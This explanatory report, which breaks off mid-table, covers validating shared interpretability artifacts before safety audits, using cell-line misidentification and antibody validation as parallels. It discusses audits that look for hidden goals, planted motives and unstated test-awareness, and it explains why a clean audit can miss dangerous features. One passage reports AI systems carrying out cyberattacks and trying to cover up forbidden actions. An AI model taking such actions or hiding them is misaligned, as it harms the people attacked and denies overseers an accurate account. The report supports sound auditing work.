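# Validating Shared Interpretability Artifacts Before They Are Used in Safety Audits

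## What interpretability artifacts are and how auditors come to depend on them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, transforms long lists of numbers that people can't understand by looking at them. Researchers have built tools that turn parts of those lists into something readable. Most of these tools must be trained on large amounts of data, which costs a lot, so one team usually trains a tool once for a given model and publishes the files for others to download. An *interpretability artifact* is a trained tool or data file of this sort.

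Some people who download artifacts are auditors. An *audit* here is an investigation meant to support or reject a claim about a model's safety, such as the claim that the model has no hidden goal. An auditor who studies a model using someone else's artifact depends on that person's work. If the artifact was made for a different version of the model, misses the part that matters or contains wrong descriptions, the audit can reach a false conclusion even if the auditor makes no mistakes. Biology has had a similar problem, because laboratories share cell lines and buy antibodies from suppliers, and both practices have spread bad material through published research.

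*Validation* means showing through testing that an artifact is good enough for one stated use. *Provenance* is the record of where an artifact came from and what people have done to it since. *Certification* is a statement by a named body that an artifact met a published standard. An artifact with complete provenance can still work poorly, and an artifact validated for one use may fail at another.

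### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small open model, has 32 layers and uses 2,560 numbers per token, according to the release notes for *REINS-SAE*, a set of tools for models of that family. The two main parts of each layer are attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each part reads the current list and adds its output to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Activations are the numbers in the residual stream, or anywhere else inside the model, as it processes a text.

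On the common view, a model represents a concept, or *feature*, as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across all the numbers in an activation. Most researchers have long thought that single numbers do not each stand for one concept, which makes activations harder to read. The model uses many more directions than there are numbers, so the directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few features are present at any one token. Reading an activation therefore means working out which few directions add up to it.

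### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned list. The list is the SAE's *dictionary*, and one entry, together with the rule for when it is active, is a *latent*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper behind a large Google release, write the two halves of the network this way:

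Encoder: f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Decoder: x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation and f(x) is a list of strengths, one for each latent. The function σ sets most of those strengths to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to a constant offset b_dec to produce the reconstruction x̂. SAEs differ mainly in σ. Early ones zeroed negative values and added a penalty on total strength. TopK SAEs keep the K largest strengths. The JumpReLU type that Google used zeroes any strength below a threshold learned separately for each latent.

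Training adjusts the matrices, offsets and thresholds to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second counts the active latents, and λ is the price of each one. (For the SAEs in its release, Google replaced the plain count with a penalty for straying from a target number, and added another on latents that fire too often.)

For example, let x = (3, 2), let two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the encoder gives each a strength of 2 and the offset is zero. The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 1.6). It is off by 0.2 in the first number and 0.4 in the second, so the squared error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. Two latents are active, so the loss is 0.2 + 2λ.

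If the SAE uses only the second latent, the best strength is 3.4, which gives (2.04, 2.72), a squared error of 1.44 and a loss of 1.44 + λ. For any λ above 1.24, this worse reconstruction has the lower loss. Training with such a λ pushes the SAE towards leaving out the first latent, and somebody reading its output would not see that direction, although the activation is unchanged.

The loss also rewards directions for helping to reconstruct activations with few active latents, whether or not they match concepts the model uses. Calling one of the SAE's latents a "feature" is therefore a hypothesis that the model uses the matching concept.

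### Scores for a dictionary

Dictionary makers usually publish a few standard scores. *L0* is the number of active latents, averaged over many tokens; in the example it is 2. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary reproduces. It equals one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If the average activation in the example were (1, 1), guessing it would give a squared error of 2² + 1² = 5. The SAE's squared error of 0.2 is 4% of that, so the explained variance would be 96%.

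*Loss increase* measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when it uses the SAE's reconstruction in place of its real activations. The tester runs the model on some text, substitutes the reconstruction at one point, and runs the remaining layers on the result. Errors that don't affect the later layers' computation don't raise the loss, but even a small error can raise it a lot if it lies in a direction those layers depend on.

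SAEs that score similarly on one measure can differ on the other. McDougall and colleagues computed both on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Explained variance was roughly the same wherever in a layer the SAE was placed, but the loss increase was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on attention or MLP outputs. A likely reason is that an error in the residual stream distorts everything passed on from earlier layers, not just the contribution of one attention or MLP component.

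McDougall and colleagues write that there is "no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric" for an SAE or its latents, so auditors have no agreed score to go by. All three scores are also averages. A feature that appears in one token out of a million barely affects them, so a dictionary could lack it altogether and still score very well. Safety auditors are often looking for such rare features.

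### Transcoders, labels and other artifacts

Several tools related to the SAE are also in use. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input through a few active latents, so it describes a step of computation, whereas an SAE describes a state. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers to capture features that span them. A cross-layer transcoder does the same for the computations of all the MLPs together. Researchers use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how latents in earlier layers feed into later ones and finally the output.

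A dictionary is a table of numbers. To use it, people need *labels*, short descriptions of what each latent responds to. Dictionaries can hold millions of latents, far too many to interpret by hand, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, points out. So a language model usually writes each label after reading passages on which the latent is active. In Google's version, the language model also sees passages on which the latent is inactive, then uses its own label to predict which of a new set of passages will activate the latent.

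Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations in text instead of using a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a paragraph of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph alone. Training rewards good reconstruction. Here too, the objective does not require the text to be true, and the paragraphs sometimes contain invented details.

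The Jacobian lens is simpler, using one linear map per layer to translate activations into words the model may be representing. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey released an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*, along with ready-made lenses for others to download.

### Gemma Scope 2 and other shared releases

Gemma 3 is a family of Google language models whose weights anyone can download. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a set of artifacts for the whole family, which it said was, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. Making it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, so few auditors could repeat the work to check it.

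The release covers five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a pretrained version and an instruction-tuned (chat) version. Every layer has SAEs at three places: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. At each place, the SAEs come in two widths, about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and with two target values of L0, which makes 12 SAEs per layer. Each layer also has eight transcoders. Four layers of each model have a finer selection, which includes residual-stream SAEs with a million latents. For one combination of settings at these layers, Google also published copies that differ only in the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Crosscoders span the same four layers, and the two smallest models also have cross-layer transcoders.

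Google trained the chat-model SAEs by starting from the SAEs for the pretrained models and continuing training on conversations, with user prompts from two public datasets and replies from the Gemma models. Each chat-model SAE therefore has a similar name and much the same dictionary as the pretrained-model SAE it started from.

An auditor has to choose among these artifacts. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with 262,000 latents and an L0 between 30 and 60 for finding features tied to a behaviour, and transcoders for tracing circuits. The model card for the 4-billion-parameter chat model, Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page on Hugging Face, gives similar advice but contains two mistakes that look like leftovers from another card. It describes one of its own folders as holding SAEs for the 270-million-parameter pretrained model, and its sample code requests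 layer 12 from that folder. Layer 12 is one of the four chosen layers of the 270-million model; those of the 4-billion model are 9, 17, 22 and 29. These are small mistakes in a careful release, but an auditor first needs to know which model the files belong to.

Other releases are narrower. In January 2025, the company Goodfire published SAEs for two of Meta's Llama models. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reports that they cover a single layer in each model, layer 50 of the larger (L0 of 121) and layer 19 of the smaller (L0 of 91). An auditor who relies on the SAE for the 70B model can examine only layer 50 with it. Qwen-Scope, a newer suite, covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series.

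Individuals and paper authors upload dictionaries too. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has an SAE for each of the model's 64 layers, all trained on 110 million tokens of programming text. Its maker built it to help train a draft model, a small network that speeds up text generation. An auditor could still load it to look for signs of deception in ordinary conversation, although nobody built it for that use. REINS-SAE includes the weights that go with a 2026 conference paper but not the training text, so later users cannot see what the dictionary had a chance to learn.

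Two shared tools give users access to these files. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up a latent, see the passages that activate it most, read its label and try out its effect on the model. It hosts Gemma Scope 2 and demonstrations of NLAs and the J++ lens. SAELens is a software library that downloads and loads published SAEs. The user enters the names of a release and an SAE within it, and those two names determine which dictionary the audit relies on.

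### From model to audit claim

An audit finding that rests on a shared dictionary is the end of a chain, and different people make its links.

| Link | Who makes it | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer, such as Google for Gemma 3 | The dictionary's maker used the same weights as the ones under audit |
| Activations | The dictionary's maker, who runs chosen text through the model | The text resembles the situations that matter for the audit |
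| Dictionary | A laboratory, a company or an individual | Its latents match features, and the important features are among them |
| Label | Usually a language model, working from selected passages | The words fit what the latent responds to |
| Audit claim | The auditor | The infrastructure delivered the right dictionary with the right labels |

Suppose an auditor reports that a chat model was "planning to deceive" at some point in a conversation. The auditor observed only that a latent became active. A language model generated that phrase as the latent's label from a few dozen passages, perhaps a year earlier and perhaps for someone studying fiction. The label may well be right, but usually neither the auditor nor the people who run Neuronpedia, the site that displays it, have tested it. The reader of the audit usually hasn't tested it either, and sees only the phrase.

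Auditors can rely on fewer artifacts by reading the model's own neurons, the individual units of its MLPs, which need no extra training. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons are far easier to describe than the field had assumed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) finds that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that have had further training. Auditors who use neurons don't need a dictionary, but they may still rely on labels and lenses that can be wrong. Shone and Dunlap, for example, chose their neurons partly from automated descriptions and Jacobian-lens readouts.

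### What laboratories and auditors use the tools for

The large laboratories have recently focused less on studying SAEs and more on getting results with whatever tools they have. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move from reverse-engineering models to problems that bear directly on safety. Google DeepMind's announcement of Gemma Scope 2 also mentions that the company has given basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Work on SAEs has not stopped, however. According to *Circuits Updates* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026), a new variety was being developed in a fellowship programme at Anthropic in June.

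Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026). Its main aim used to be to explain fully how neural networks work by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems than before. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that AI systems have done things that need explaining, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey wants white-box monitoring, which inspects activations directly, and forensic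 work on what drove a model's decisions in such incidents.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that staff used NLAs in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, partly to look for signs that a model recognized it was being tested without saying so. The company's auditors made those NLAs themselves. Anthropic has also released NLAs for several open models, and anyone who audits with one of those relies on an artifact someone else made, as users of Gemma Scope 2 do.

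### Three kinds of audit claim

How good an artifact has to be depends on what the auditor wants to conclude from it.

The most modest claim is that a feature is present, for example that the model represented the user as a child or the conversation as a test. One latent that tracks the feature is enough to support this claim, even if the rest of the dictionary is poor or lacks many other features. The main danger is a false alarm, which the auditor can guard against by checking the latent on new text where the feature is clearly present or clearly absent.

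A claim that a feature caused a behaviour needs more than evidence that the feature was active, since a feature can be active during a behaviour without contributing to it. The auditor has to change something and watch the result, or find evidence outside the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA's text so that a planned "rabbit" became a "mouse" and converted the edit back into a change in the activation. The model then produced the new rhyme about half the time. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA text suggested the model believed the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found translated prompts paired with untranslated replies. The finding therefore no longer depends on the NLA, which could have been wrong about much else.

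An auditor's claim to have looked and found nothing dangerous depends most on the tool, because any fault in the chain produces the same clean result as a safe model. The dictionary must contain a latent for the dangerous feature, the latent must fire when the feature is present, the label must lead the auditor to it, and the test conversations must bring the feature out. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and they list how much is missing and how much that matters in practice as an open problem. NLAs have no fixed dictionary, but the ones that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated explain 60 to 80% of the variance, and their text does not capture the rest.

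The losses add up quickly. In a hypothetical case where each of those four conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the search succeeds about 66% of the time. If an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that the model hides something, and the tool never gives false alarms, a clean result should lower that suspicion to 3.7%, which is a useful reduction. If the search succeeds only 15% of the time, a clean result lowers the suspicion only to 8.6%. A success rate that low is plausible. In one trial at Anthropic, auditors with NLAs and no access to the training data uncovered a planted motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, though naming the exact motive is harder than noticing that something is wrong.

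So an auditor who wants to report that something is absent needs to know how often the tool misses things that are present. Explained variance, L0 and loss increase do not measure this rate. Measuring it requires a *test model*, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour.

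## Misidentified cell lines: how the wrong material spread and what identity tests changed

Biologists began sharing cell lines widely in the 1950s, long before they could reliably check what they had received. A *cell line* is a population of cells that descends from one tissue sample and keeps dividing indefinitely in the laboratory. Researchers can freeze some of the cells, thaw them years later and send some to colleagues. Sharing lets other laboratories repeat an experiment on the same cells and use the same published measurements. Detailed molecular data are public for more than 1,000 cancer lines (Souren, Fusenig and colleagues, 2022, *Cell line authentication*), but researchers can rely on those data only if their cells are the line named on the label.

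The first human line of this kind, HeLa, came from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer. George Gey and colleagues established it in 1951, and laboratories around the world soon wanted it. *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* (Weiskirchen, 2026) reports that researchers often carried early stocks between laboratories in thermos flasks wrapped in newspaper, without standard names or quarantine.

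A cell line can lose its identity when somebody mislabels a flask or when a few stray cells get into the culture, for instance on a pipette that has touched another one. If the stray cells grow faster than the original cells, they eventually replace them, as *Rapid detection of low‐level HeLa cell contamination in cell culture* explains. HeLa cells grow unusually fast in many kinds of culture medium. Suppose one cell in 10,000 is a stray, and the stray cells double every day while the original cells double every two days. The stray cells will make up half the culture after about 27 days and 99% after about 40, while the label on the flask stays the same.

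New lines are especially vulnerable to contamination. When a struggling culture suddenly starts growing quickly, a researcher may believe that a new line has established itself, when the growth comes from cells of an older line.

### HeLa and the first warnings

Stanley Gartler, a geneticist at the University of Washington, was interested in the enzyme G6PD because people inherit different variants of it, which helps trace cells' ancestry. In 1967 he used genetic markers to show that HeLa had taken over 18 supposedly different cell lines. (Souren and colleagues say 19, citing his 1968 paper.) In the 1970s Walter Nelson-Rees also examined the chromosomes more closely. HeLa cells carry the type A variant of G6PD and have no Y chromosome. Nelson-Rees eventually found more than 40 "unique" cultures that were really HeLa.

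Both men met disbelief and resentment, Weiskirchen writes, and in 1981 *Nature* accused Nelson-Rees of vigilantism. A more reasonable objection, which Gartler had raised himself, was that some experiments need only a human cell of any sort, so the mistake hardly affects them. But it is a serious problem for research on a specific cancer. Gartler showed that HEp-2, supposedly a laryngeal cancer line, was misidentified, yet more than 50 years later the *International Journal of Cancer* was still receiving manuscripts that used it as a laryngeal cancer line. Souren and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers spent about $990 million on 9,894 papers using HEp-2 or Intestine 407, another line that Gartler showed was misidentified.

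### MDA-MB-435

One of the best-documented cases, which doesn't involve HeLa, is the line MDA-MB-435. Researchers at the MD Anderson Hospital in Texas reported starting it in January 1976 with cells from a 31-year-old woman with breast cancer. It grew quickly and spread readily in mice, so it became a favourite for studying how breast cancer spreads. In 1992 the US National Cancer Institute added it to the NCI-60, its panel of lines for screening cancer drugs. *Authentication of M14 melanoma cell line proves misidentification of MDA‐MB‐435 breast cancer* (Korch, Hall and colleagues, 2017) reports that 1,205 publications between 1982 and 2016 named the line in the title or abstract.

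The problem was first noticed in 2000, when researchers measured gene activity across the NCI-60 and found that MDA-MB-435 resembled the melanoma lines rather than the breast cancer lines. Stocks from laboratories around the world showed the same pattern, so the error was not confined to one laboratory. Several kinds of genetic test then showed that MDA-MB-435 and a melanoma line called M14 came from the same person.

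The line's defenders had two main replies. The first was that the cells can make proteins typical of breast tissue, and that cancer cells sometimes switch on genes belonging to other tissues, so the melanoma genes might be misleading. *Density-dependent lineage instability of MDA-MB-435 breast cancer cells* takes this side. The second reply, in a 2009 letter, was that M14 supposedly came from a man and MDA-MB-435 from a woman. MDA-MB-435 cells have two X chromosomes, so perhaps M14 was the mislabeled line. This was a fair point, because a genetic match between two lines doesn't show which label is wrong.

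Frozen samples stored by Donald Morton, who had established M14, settled the question. The International Cell Line Authentication Committee (ICLAC), a group of volunteer scientists, obtained two vials of M14 from his store dated December 2, 1975, seven weeks before anyone put MDA-MB-435 into culture. The store also held blood serum taken from the M14 patient in 1973 and a second line grown from his white blood cells. All of these samples matched one another and MDA-MB-435. The committee also compiled 29 genetic profiles from its own tests and other people's publications, and found no sample of MDA-MB-435 from a different donor.

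Korch and colleagues also explained the missing Y chromosome. M14 had lost most of it, and a surviving piece had attached to chromosome 22. The second X was most likely a copy of the first, since every X-chromosome marker they examined showed only one variant. Loss of the Y chromosome is common. In a survey of 1,843 human lines, 331 recorded as male looked female on the standard test.

The mix-up probably happened before 1982. That year the originator deposited a variant of the line, MDA-MB-435S, and noted that faster-growing, spindle-shaped cells had emerged in the culture. These cells were probably M14. Stocks around the world agreed with each other because they all came from the misidentified cells that the originator had passed on to colleagues and cell banks. The Texas laboratory had tested its line for contamination by HeLa, but not by other cell lines.

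Genetic evidence that MDA-MB-435 was not a breast line was in print by 2007, but 123 of the 221 papers that used it between 2013 and 2016 (56%) still called it one. Other researchers used the line knowing it had been reclassified. *Histone deacetylase activity mediates acquired resistance towards structurally diverse HSP90 inhibitors* acknowledges the reclassification and defends the line as a well-studied model of an advanced type of cancer cell. That is a legitimate reason if the conclusions don't depend on the tissue. The same paper reports confirming the line's identity by a DNA test, but cells can match the reference for MDA-MB-435 perfectly and still come from a melanoma.

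### How STR profiling works

The DNA test is short tandem repeat (STR) profiling, which cell biologists adapted from forensic science. At certain sites in human DNA, a unit of two to six letters repeats several times in a row. The number of repeats varies from person to person but changes little over years of cell culture. Everyone inherits one copy of each site from each parent, so a site yields two numbers, called *alleles*, or one if the copies are the same length.

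The laboratory extracts DNA from the cells, makes many copies of the chosen sites and measures the copies' lengths to count the repeats. An American standard, ASN-0002, originally specified eight sites and now specifies 13. Weiskirchen reports that with 13 sites, the chance that two unrelated people share a full profile is a few in a million billion. A test takes half a day and costs less than €40.

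Korch and colleagues published their profiles, so anyone can redo the comparison between the M14 patient's serum and MDA-MB-435S. Here are four of the 16 sites:

| Site | Patient's serum | MDA-MB-435S | Shared alleles |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH01 | 6, 7 | 6, 7 | 2 |
| D5S818 | 11, 12 | 12 | 1 |
| CSF1PO | 11 | 11, 12 | 1 |
| Amelogenin (sex marker) | X, Y | X | 1 |

Over all 16 sites, the serum has 30 alleles, the cell line has 24, and they share 23. The Tanabe formula, which Korch and colleagues used, divides twice the shared alleles by the total in both profiles:

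2 × 23 / (30 + 24) = 85%

The Masters formula divides the number of shared alleles by the number of alleles in the questioned sample, which gives 23/24, or 96%. The same two samples therefore get quite different scores depending on the formula, and a percentage reported without its formula is hard to interpret.

Under ASN-0002, a score of 80% or more is a match, 60 to 79% requires further investigation, and anything lower is a mismatch. The threshold is below 100% because cancer cells lose alleles and sometimes gain them as they divide. An 80% match means that the profiles are close enough for one donor to be the likely source of both. It does not mean that 80% of the cells are right or that the label has an 80% chance of being right. Some users of the Tanabe formula require 90% to call two samples the same line, and MDA-MB-435S would have failed that test against the serum. The match was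 still convincing because many samples and kinds of evidence agreed.

### What a match leaves open

STR profiling identifies a person, so it can't reliably separate two lines from the same one. The colon cancer lines SW480 and SW620 are an example. Among mouse lines, *Interlaboratory study to validate a STR profiling method for intraspecies identification* found matches of 85 to 95% between parent lines and their derivatives. (Shared dictionaries present a similar difficulty, since Google made the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for chat models by further training the ones for pretrained models.)

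Cells can also change without becoming a different line. *Human Rhabdomyosarcoma Cell Lines for Rhabdomyosarcoma Research* describes an experiment in which the profiles of two out of four leukaemia lines changed as subgroups of cells outgrew the rest. Changes that leave the profile intact are harder to notice. Weiskirchen points out that heavy gene editing can rearrange a cell's chromosomes and alter its behaviour while its STR profile still matches.

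The test also does not show which tissue the cells came from. The standard kits detect human DNA, so they will usually miss mouse cells, bacteria and other non-human contamination.

Even a mixture of two human cell lines can pass an identity test. *Cell line authentication* (Ralston and Haskayne, 2026) describes a sample of the CHP-212 line that a commercial testing laboratory received. It scored 83% against its reference, which made it officially "related". But it had extra alleles at many sites, which further analysis traced to a second line, NCI-H1299. A laboratory that looked only at the percentage would have kept using the culture.

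Finally, an identity test needs a reference profile to compare the sample with. In 2025, 7% of the samples sent to that laboratory for authentication had no public reference profile, up from 5.5% the year before. Souren and colleagues once accepted a supposed lung cancer line because its profile matched nothing in the databases. Two years later, the profile matched a known liver cancer line in an updated database.

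### Counting the papers

Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, tried to measure how much published research relies on the wrong cells. They started with the 451 lines that ICLAC then listed as misidentified with no genuine stock left. Using a large citation database, they found the paper that first reported the line for 255 of these and collected everything that cited those papers. They also searched titles, abstracts and keywords for the names of all 451 lines. Names such as "WISH" and "OF" produced many irrelevant results, so they read random samples of 100 papers and refined the search until they had removed the systematic errors. In the final samples, 6.5% of the papers were irrelevant, and they put the upper limit for that share at 10%.

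The search found 32,755 papers, a little under 0.8% of the literature on cells. Other researchers had cited these more than 500,000 times. Horbach and Halffman also describe this as about half a million citing papers, though the number of separate papers must be smaller if some cite several of the 32,755. Using a misidentified line, or citing a paper that did, doesn't prove that a paper is wrong. The search could also have missed papers that used these lines. If a paper didn't cite the line's original announcement, the search could find it only if it named the line in its title, abstract or keywords, which papers rarely do in the experience of Souren and colleagues.

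The yearly number of papers using misidentified cell lines was still rising. Of the total, 57% had appeared since 2000, decades after Gartler's work, and 36% came from the United States, so the problem was not confined to countries new to this research. But the whole literature was growing too, so the share of papers using such lines could still have been falling. Babic, Capes-Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Incidences of problematic cell lines are lower in papers that use RRIDs*, found that the share seemed to rise until 2012 and fall slightly from 2013 to 2018. This weak trend over six yearly points suggests at most a small improvement.

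Horbach and Halffman also followed a few cell lines to see what happens after a correction. In 2001, researchers reported that ALVA-31, a prostate cancer line, was actually PC-3, another prostate line. Twenty later papers used ALVA-31, and only two papers mentioned the problem. One team repeated its work on PC-3 to check that its result was not peculiar to ALVA-31, so it compared the line with itself and took the agreement as independent support.

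Corrections often fail to reach the people who need them because they appear separately from the original paper. Ralston and Haskayne observe that when someone finds that a published study used a misidentified line, they usually mention it in a new paper, which the original doesn't always link to. Horbach and Halffman proposed attaching a short notice to each affected paper, giving the line's true identity and leaving readers to judge the consequences. That seems better than mass retraction, since many of the data remain valid for the cells the researchers actually used.

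### The ICLAC Register

Anyone can check a cell line against ICLAC's free public *Register of Misidentified Cell Lines* (2026). Version 14 contains 608 entries. Genuine stock is known to exist for 48 of the listed lines but not for the other 560. HeLa is the contaminant in 145 entries, the bladder cancer line T-24 in 21 and M14 in 18. The cells come from a different species than the label indicates in 73 entries.

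Committee members decide on each entry by reviewing test data, such as STR profiles, and the history of the sample tested. They add a line only if the evidence is strong. Otherwise, they wait for more data, according to ICLAC's *Did you notice the name change?*, and anyone can ask them to reconsider an existing entry. The current version of the register has a separate sheet for lines that the committee has cleared. Weiskirchen (2026), in *ICLAC Has Released Version 14 of Its Misidentified Cell Line Register*, adds that some entries are backed by extensive testing and others by much less.

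The Register works well against old, well-known errors but does little about new ones. Ralston and Haskayne report that 4.7% of the established human lines their laboratory authenticated in 2024 were misidentified, and 2.4% in 2025. These samples came from customers who chose to test, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. None of the misidentified lines was on the Register, so the mix-ups had probably happened recently, in the laboratories growing the cells. A fault register for interpretability artifacts would have the same limitation, because it could list only faults that somebody had already found and reported.

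### Cell banks, journals and identifiers

Getting cells from a good source helps. Souren and colleagues cite an analysis of 848 leukaemia and lymphoma lines that a German cell bank received between 1990 and 2014. Over that period, the contamination rate fell from 15% to 6% among lines from their originators or certified banks, but stayed at 14 to 18% among lines from other sources, such as neighbouring laboratories.

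When a cell line changes hands without being tested, any earlier error is passed on with it. In *Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification of 6 Adenoid Cystic Carcinoma*, a laboratory tested six widely used salivary gland cancer lines and found that all six were misidentified. Three were HeLa, one was bladder cancer, one was mouse and one was rat. The laboratory had never grown HeLa alongside them and kept no bladder cancer, mouse or rat cells in its incubators, so the lines must have been misidentified before they arrived. Suppliers can also pass on errors. Souren and colleagues found that several cell banks and companies in China were selling lines contaminated with HeLa, sometimes with misleading test reports.

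Funders and journals have tried to make testing compulsory. *Standards for Cell Line Authentication and Beyond* (Almeida, Cole and Plant, 2016) lists early requirements from the US National Institutes of Health, the Prostate Cancer Foundation and the Nature journals. The results of such rules are harder to find than the rules themselves, but the *International Journal of Cancer* has published unusually good figures. Since 2010 it has required proof of identity for every human cell line in a manuscript, and a trained staff member checks the documents before peer review.

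Between July 2018 and June 2021, the journal considered 747 manuscripts with data on 4,138 human cell lines. About 65% arrived without valid documents, and 216 of the lines (5.2%) were misidentified. Roughly 40% of those were on no list of known problems, so only a test could have exposed them. The journal rejected 35 manuscripts for severe cell-line problems, including six with plainly falsified documents.

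Souren and colleagues then followed 63 manuscripts with serious problems, all of which had been explained to the authors. Other journals published 50 of them, 45 with the bad data still in place. In five cases the authors had just renamed the cell line. The rule protects the journal's own papers but does much less for the literature as a whole. One likely reason is that the experiments are already finished by the time of submission, and discarding them would waste a lot of work.

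A research resource identifier (RRID) is a cheaper measure. It is a unique code that authors include in their papers to identify a cell line, antibody or other research material. To find the code, they look up the line on a website, which displays a warning if the line is problematic. Babic and colleagues used software to extract cell-line names from about two million open-access papers, and 8.7% of the names were on a list of problematic lines. In papers with RRIDs, the figure was 3.3% (50 of 1,502).

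The difference is encouraging, but it does not come from a randomized trial, and careful authors may be more willing to use RRIDs. Babic and colleagues checked whether the RRID papers came from better journals and found that they did not. The size of the effect is less certain, because the general rate dropped to 5.1% when the software accepted only exact matches to a listed name. Many uses of listed lines are harmless, and of the 50 in the RRID papers, only about 10 seemed to deserve a closer look. Authors can also copy an RRID from an earlier paper and never see the warning.

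Old errors are still turning up. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature journal retracts error-ridden cancer biology paper cited nearly 200 times* (November 2026) reported on a liver cancer study that, among other problems, mainly used SMMC-7721, a line that is really HeLa.

The month before, the research-integrity investigator Sholto David had posted the results of a different kind of check (文, 2026, *科学“侦探”在数百篇论文中发现“不可能出现的蛋白质”*). David listed 20 common cell lines that can't make a certain protein because the gene for it is missing or mutated, then searched for papers that reported finding the protein in those cells anyway. He found 221. Of these, 49 reported the protein caspase-3 in the breast cancer line MCF-7, an error scientists had warned about in 2009.

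Some of these laboratories may have had the wrong cells, and some of the papers may be fabricated. But the researchers used antibodies to detect the proteins, and an antibody can stick to a different protein of the same weight. In that case, the cells could have been labeled correctly.

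## Unvalidated antibodies: testing a reagent for each use

An antibody is a protein that binds to a small patch, or *epitope*, on another molecule. Biologists use antibodies to find one protein among the thousands in a cell. The researcher adds the antibody to a sample, washes off whatever hasn't stuck and makes the remaining antibody visible with a dye or an enzyme. This shows where the antibody stuck but not what it stuck to. To identify the target, the researcher usually relies on the name in the supplier's catalogue, much as an auditor relies on the label of a latent.

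Some antibodies fail to bind their target, and researchers can mistake the blank result for evidence that the protein is absent. Others bind something else instead and give a clear, repeatable signal, so researchers may never suspect a problem. An antibody can also bind its target along with several unrelated proteins.

The number of antibodies on sale grew from about 10,000 to more than six million in roughly 15 years, according to *Antibody characterization is critical to enhance reproducibility in biomedical research* (Kahn, Virk and colleagues, 2024). The paper cites an estimate that about half fail even basic standards. Polyclonal antibodies are mixtures from the blood of immunized animals, so batches differ. A monoclonal antibody is a single kind produced by a line of cultured cells, and a recombinant antibody is a single kind made from a known DNA sequence. Biologists call both renewable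 because suppliers can keep producing them with little change.

### Why an antibody can work in one method and fail in another

Three methods account for much of the use of antibodies. In a western blot, the researcher breaks cells open, unfolds their proteins, separates them by size, and then adds the antibody, which marks a band wherever it binds. In immunoprecipitation, the researcher uses the antibody to pull the target protein, still folded, out of a solution. In immunofluorescence, the researcher preserves whole cells with a chemical, makes their membranes permeable, and looks for the antibody's glow under a microscope.

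Laboratories prepare samples very differently for each method, as Uhlen, Bandrowski and colleagues (2016) stressed in *A proposal for validation of antibodies*. An epitope buried inside a folded protein is inaccessible in immunoprecipitation but exposed in a blot. Other epitopes exist only while the protein is folded. The chemical that preserves cells for microscopy can also mask an epitope.

The sample also matters, because an antibody that binds a second protein will still appear specific in cells that don't make that protein. For this reason Biddle, Stylianou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the integrity and reproducibility of research that uses antibodies*, call for validation specific to both the method and the type of sample. A catalogue label of "validated" is therefore of little use unless the supplier also states which methods and sample types the antibody was validated for.

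### The knockout test

The most direct way to find out what an antibody binds is to take the target away. The tester chooses a cell line that makes plenty of the protein, then disables its gene in some of the cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. These are the *knockout* cells. The tester runs them and the unedited cells through the same protocol, side by side. In a western blot, the results read as follows:

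| Unedited cells | Knockout cells | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
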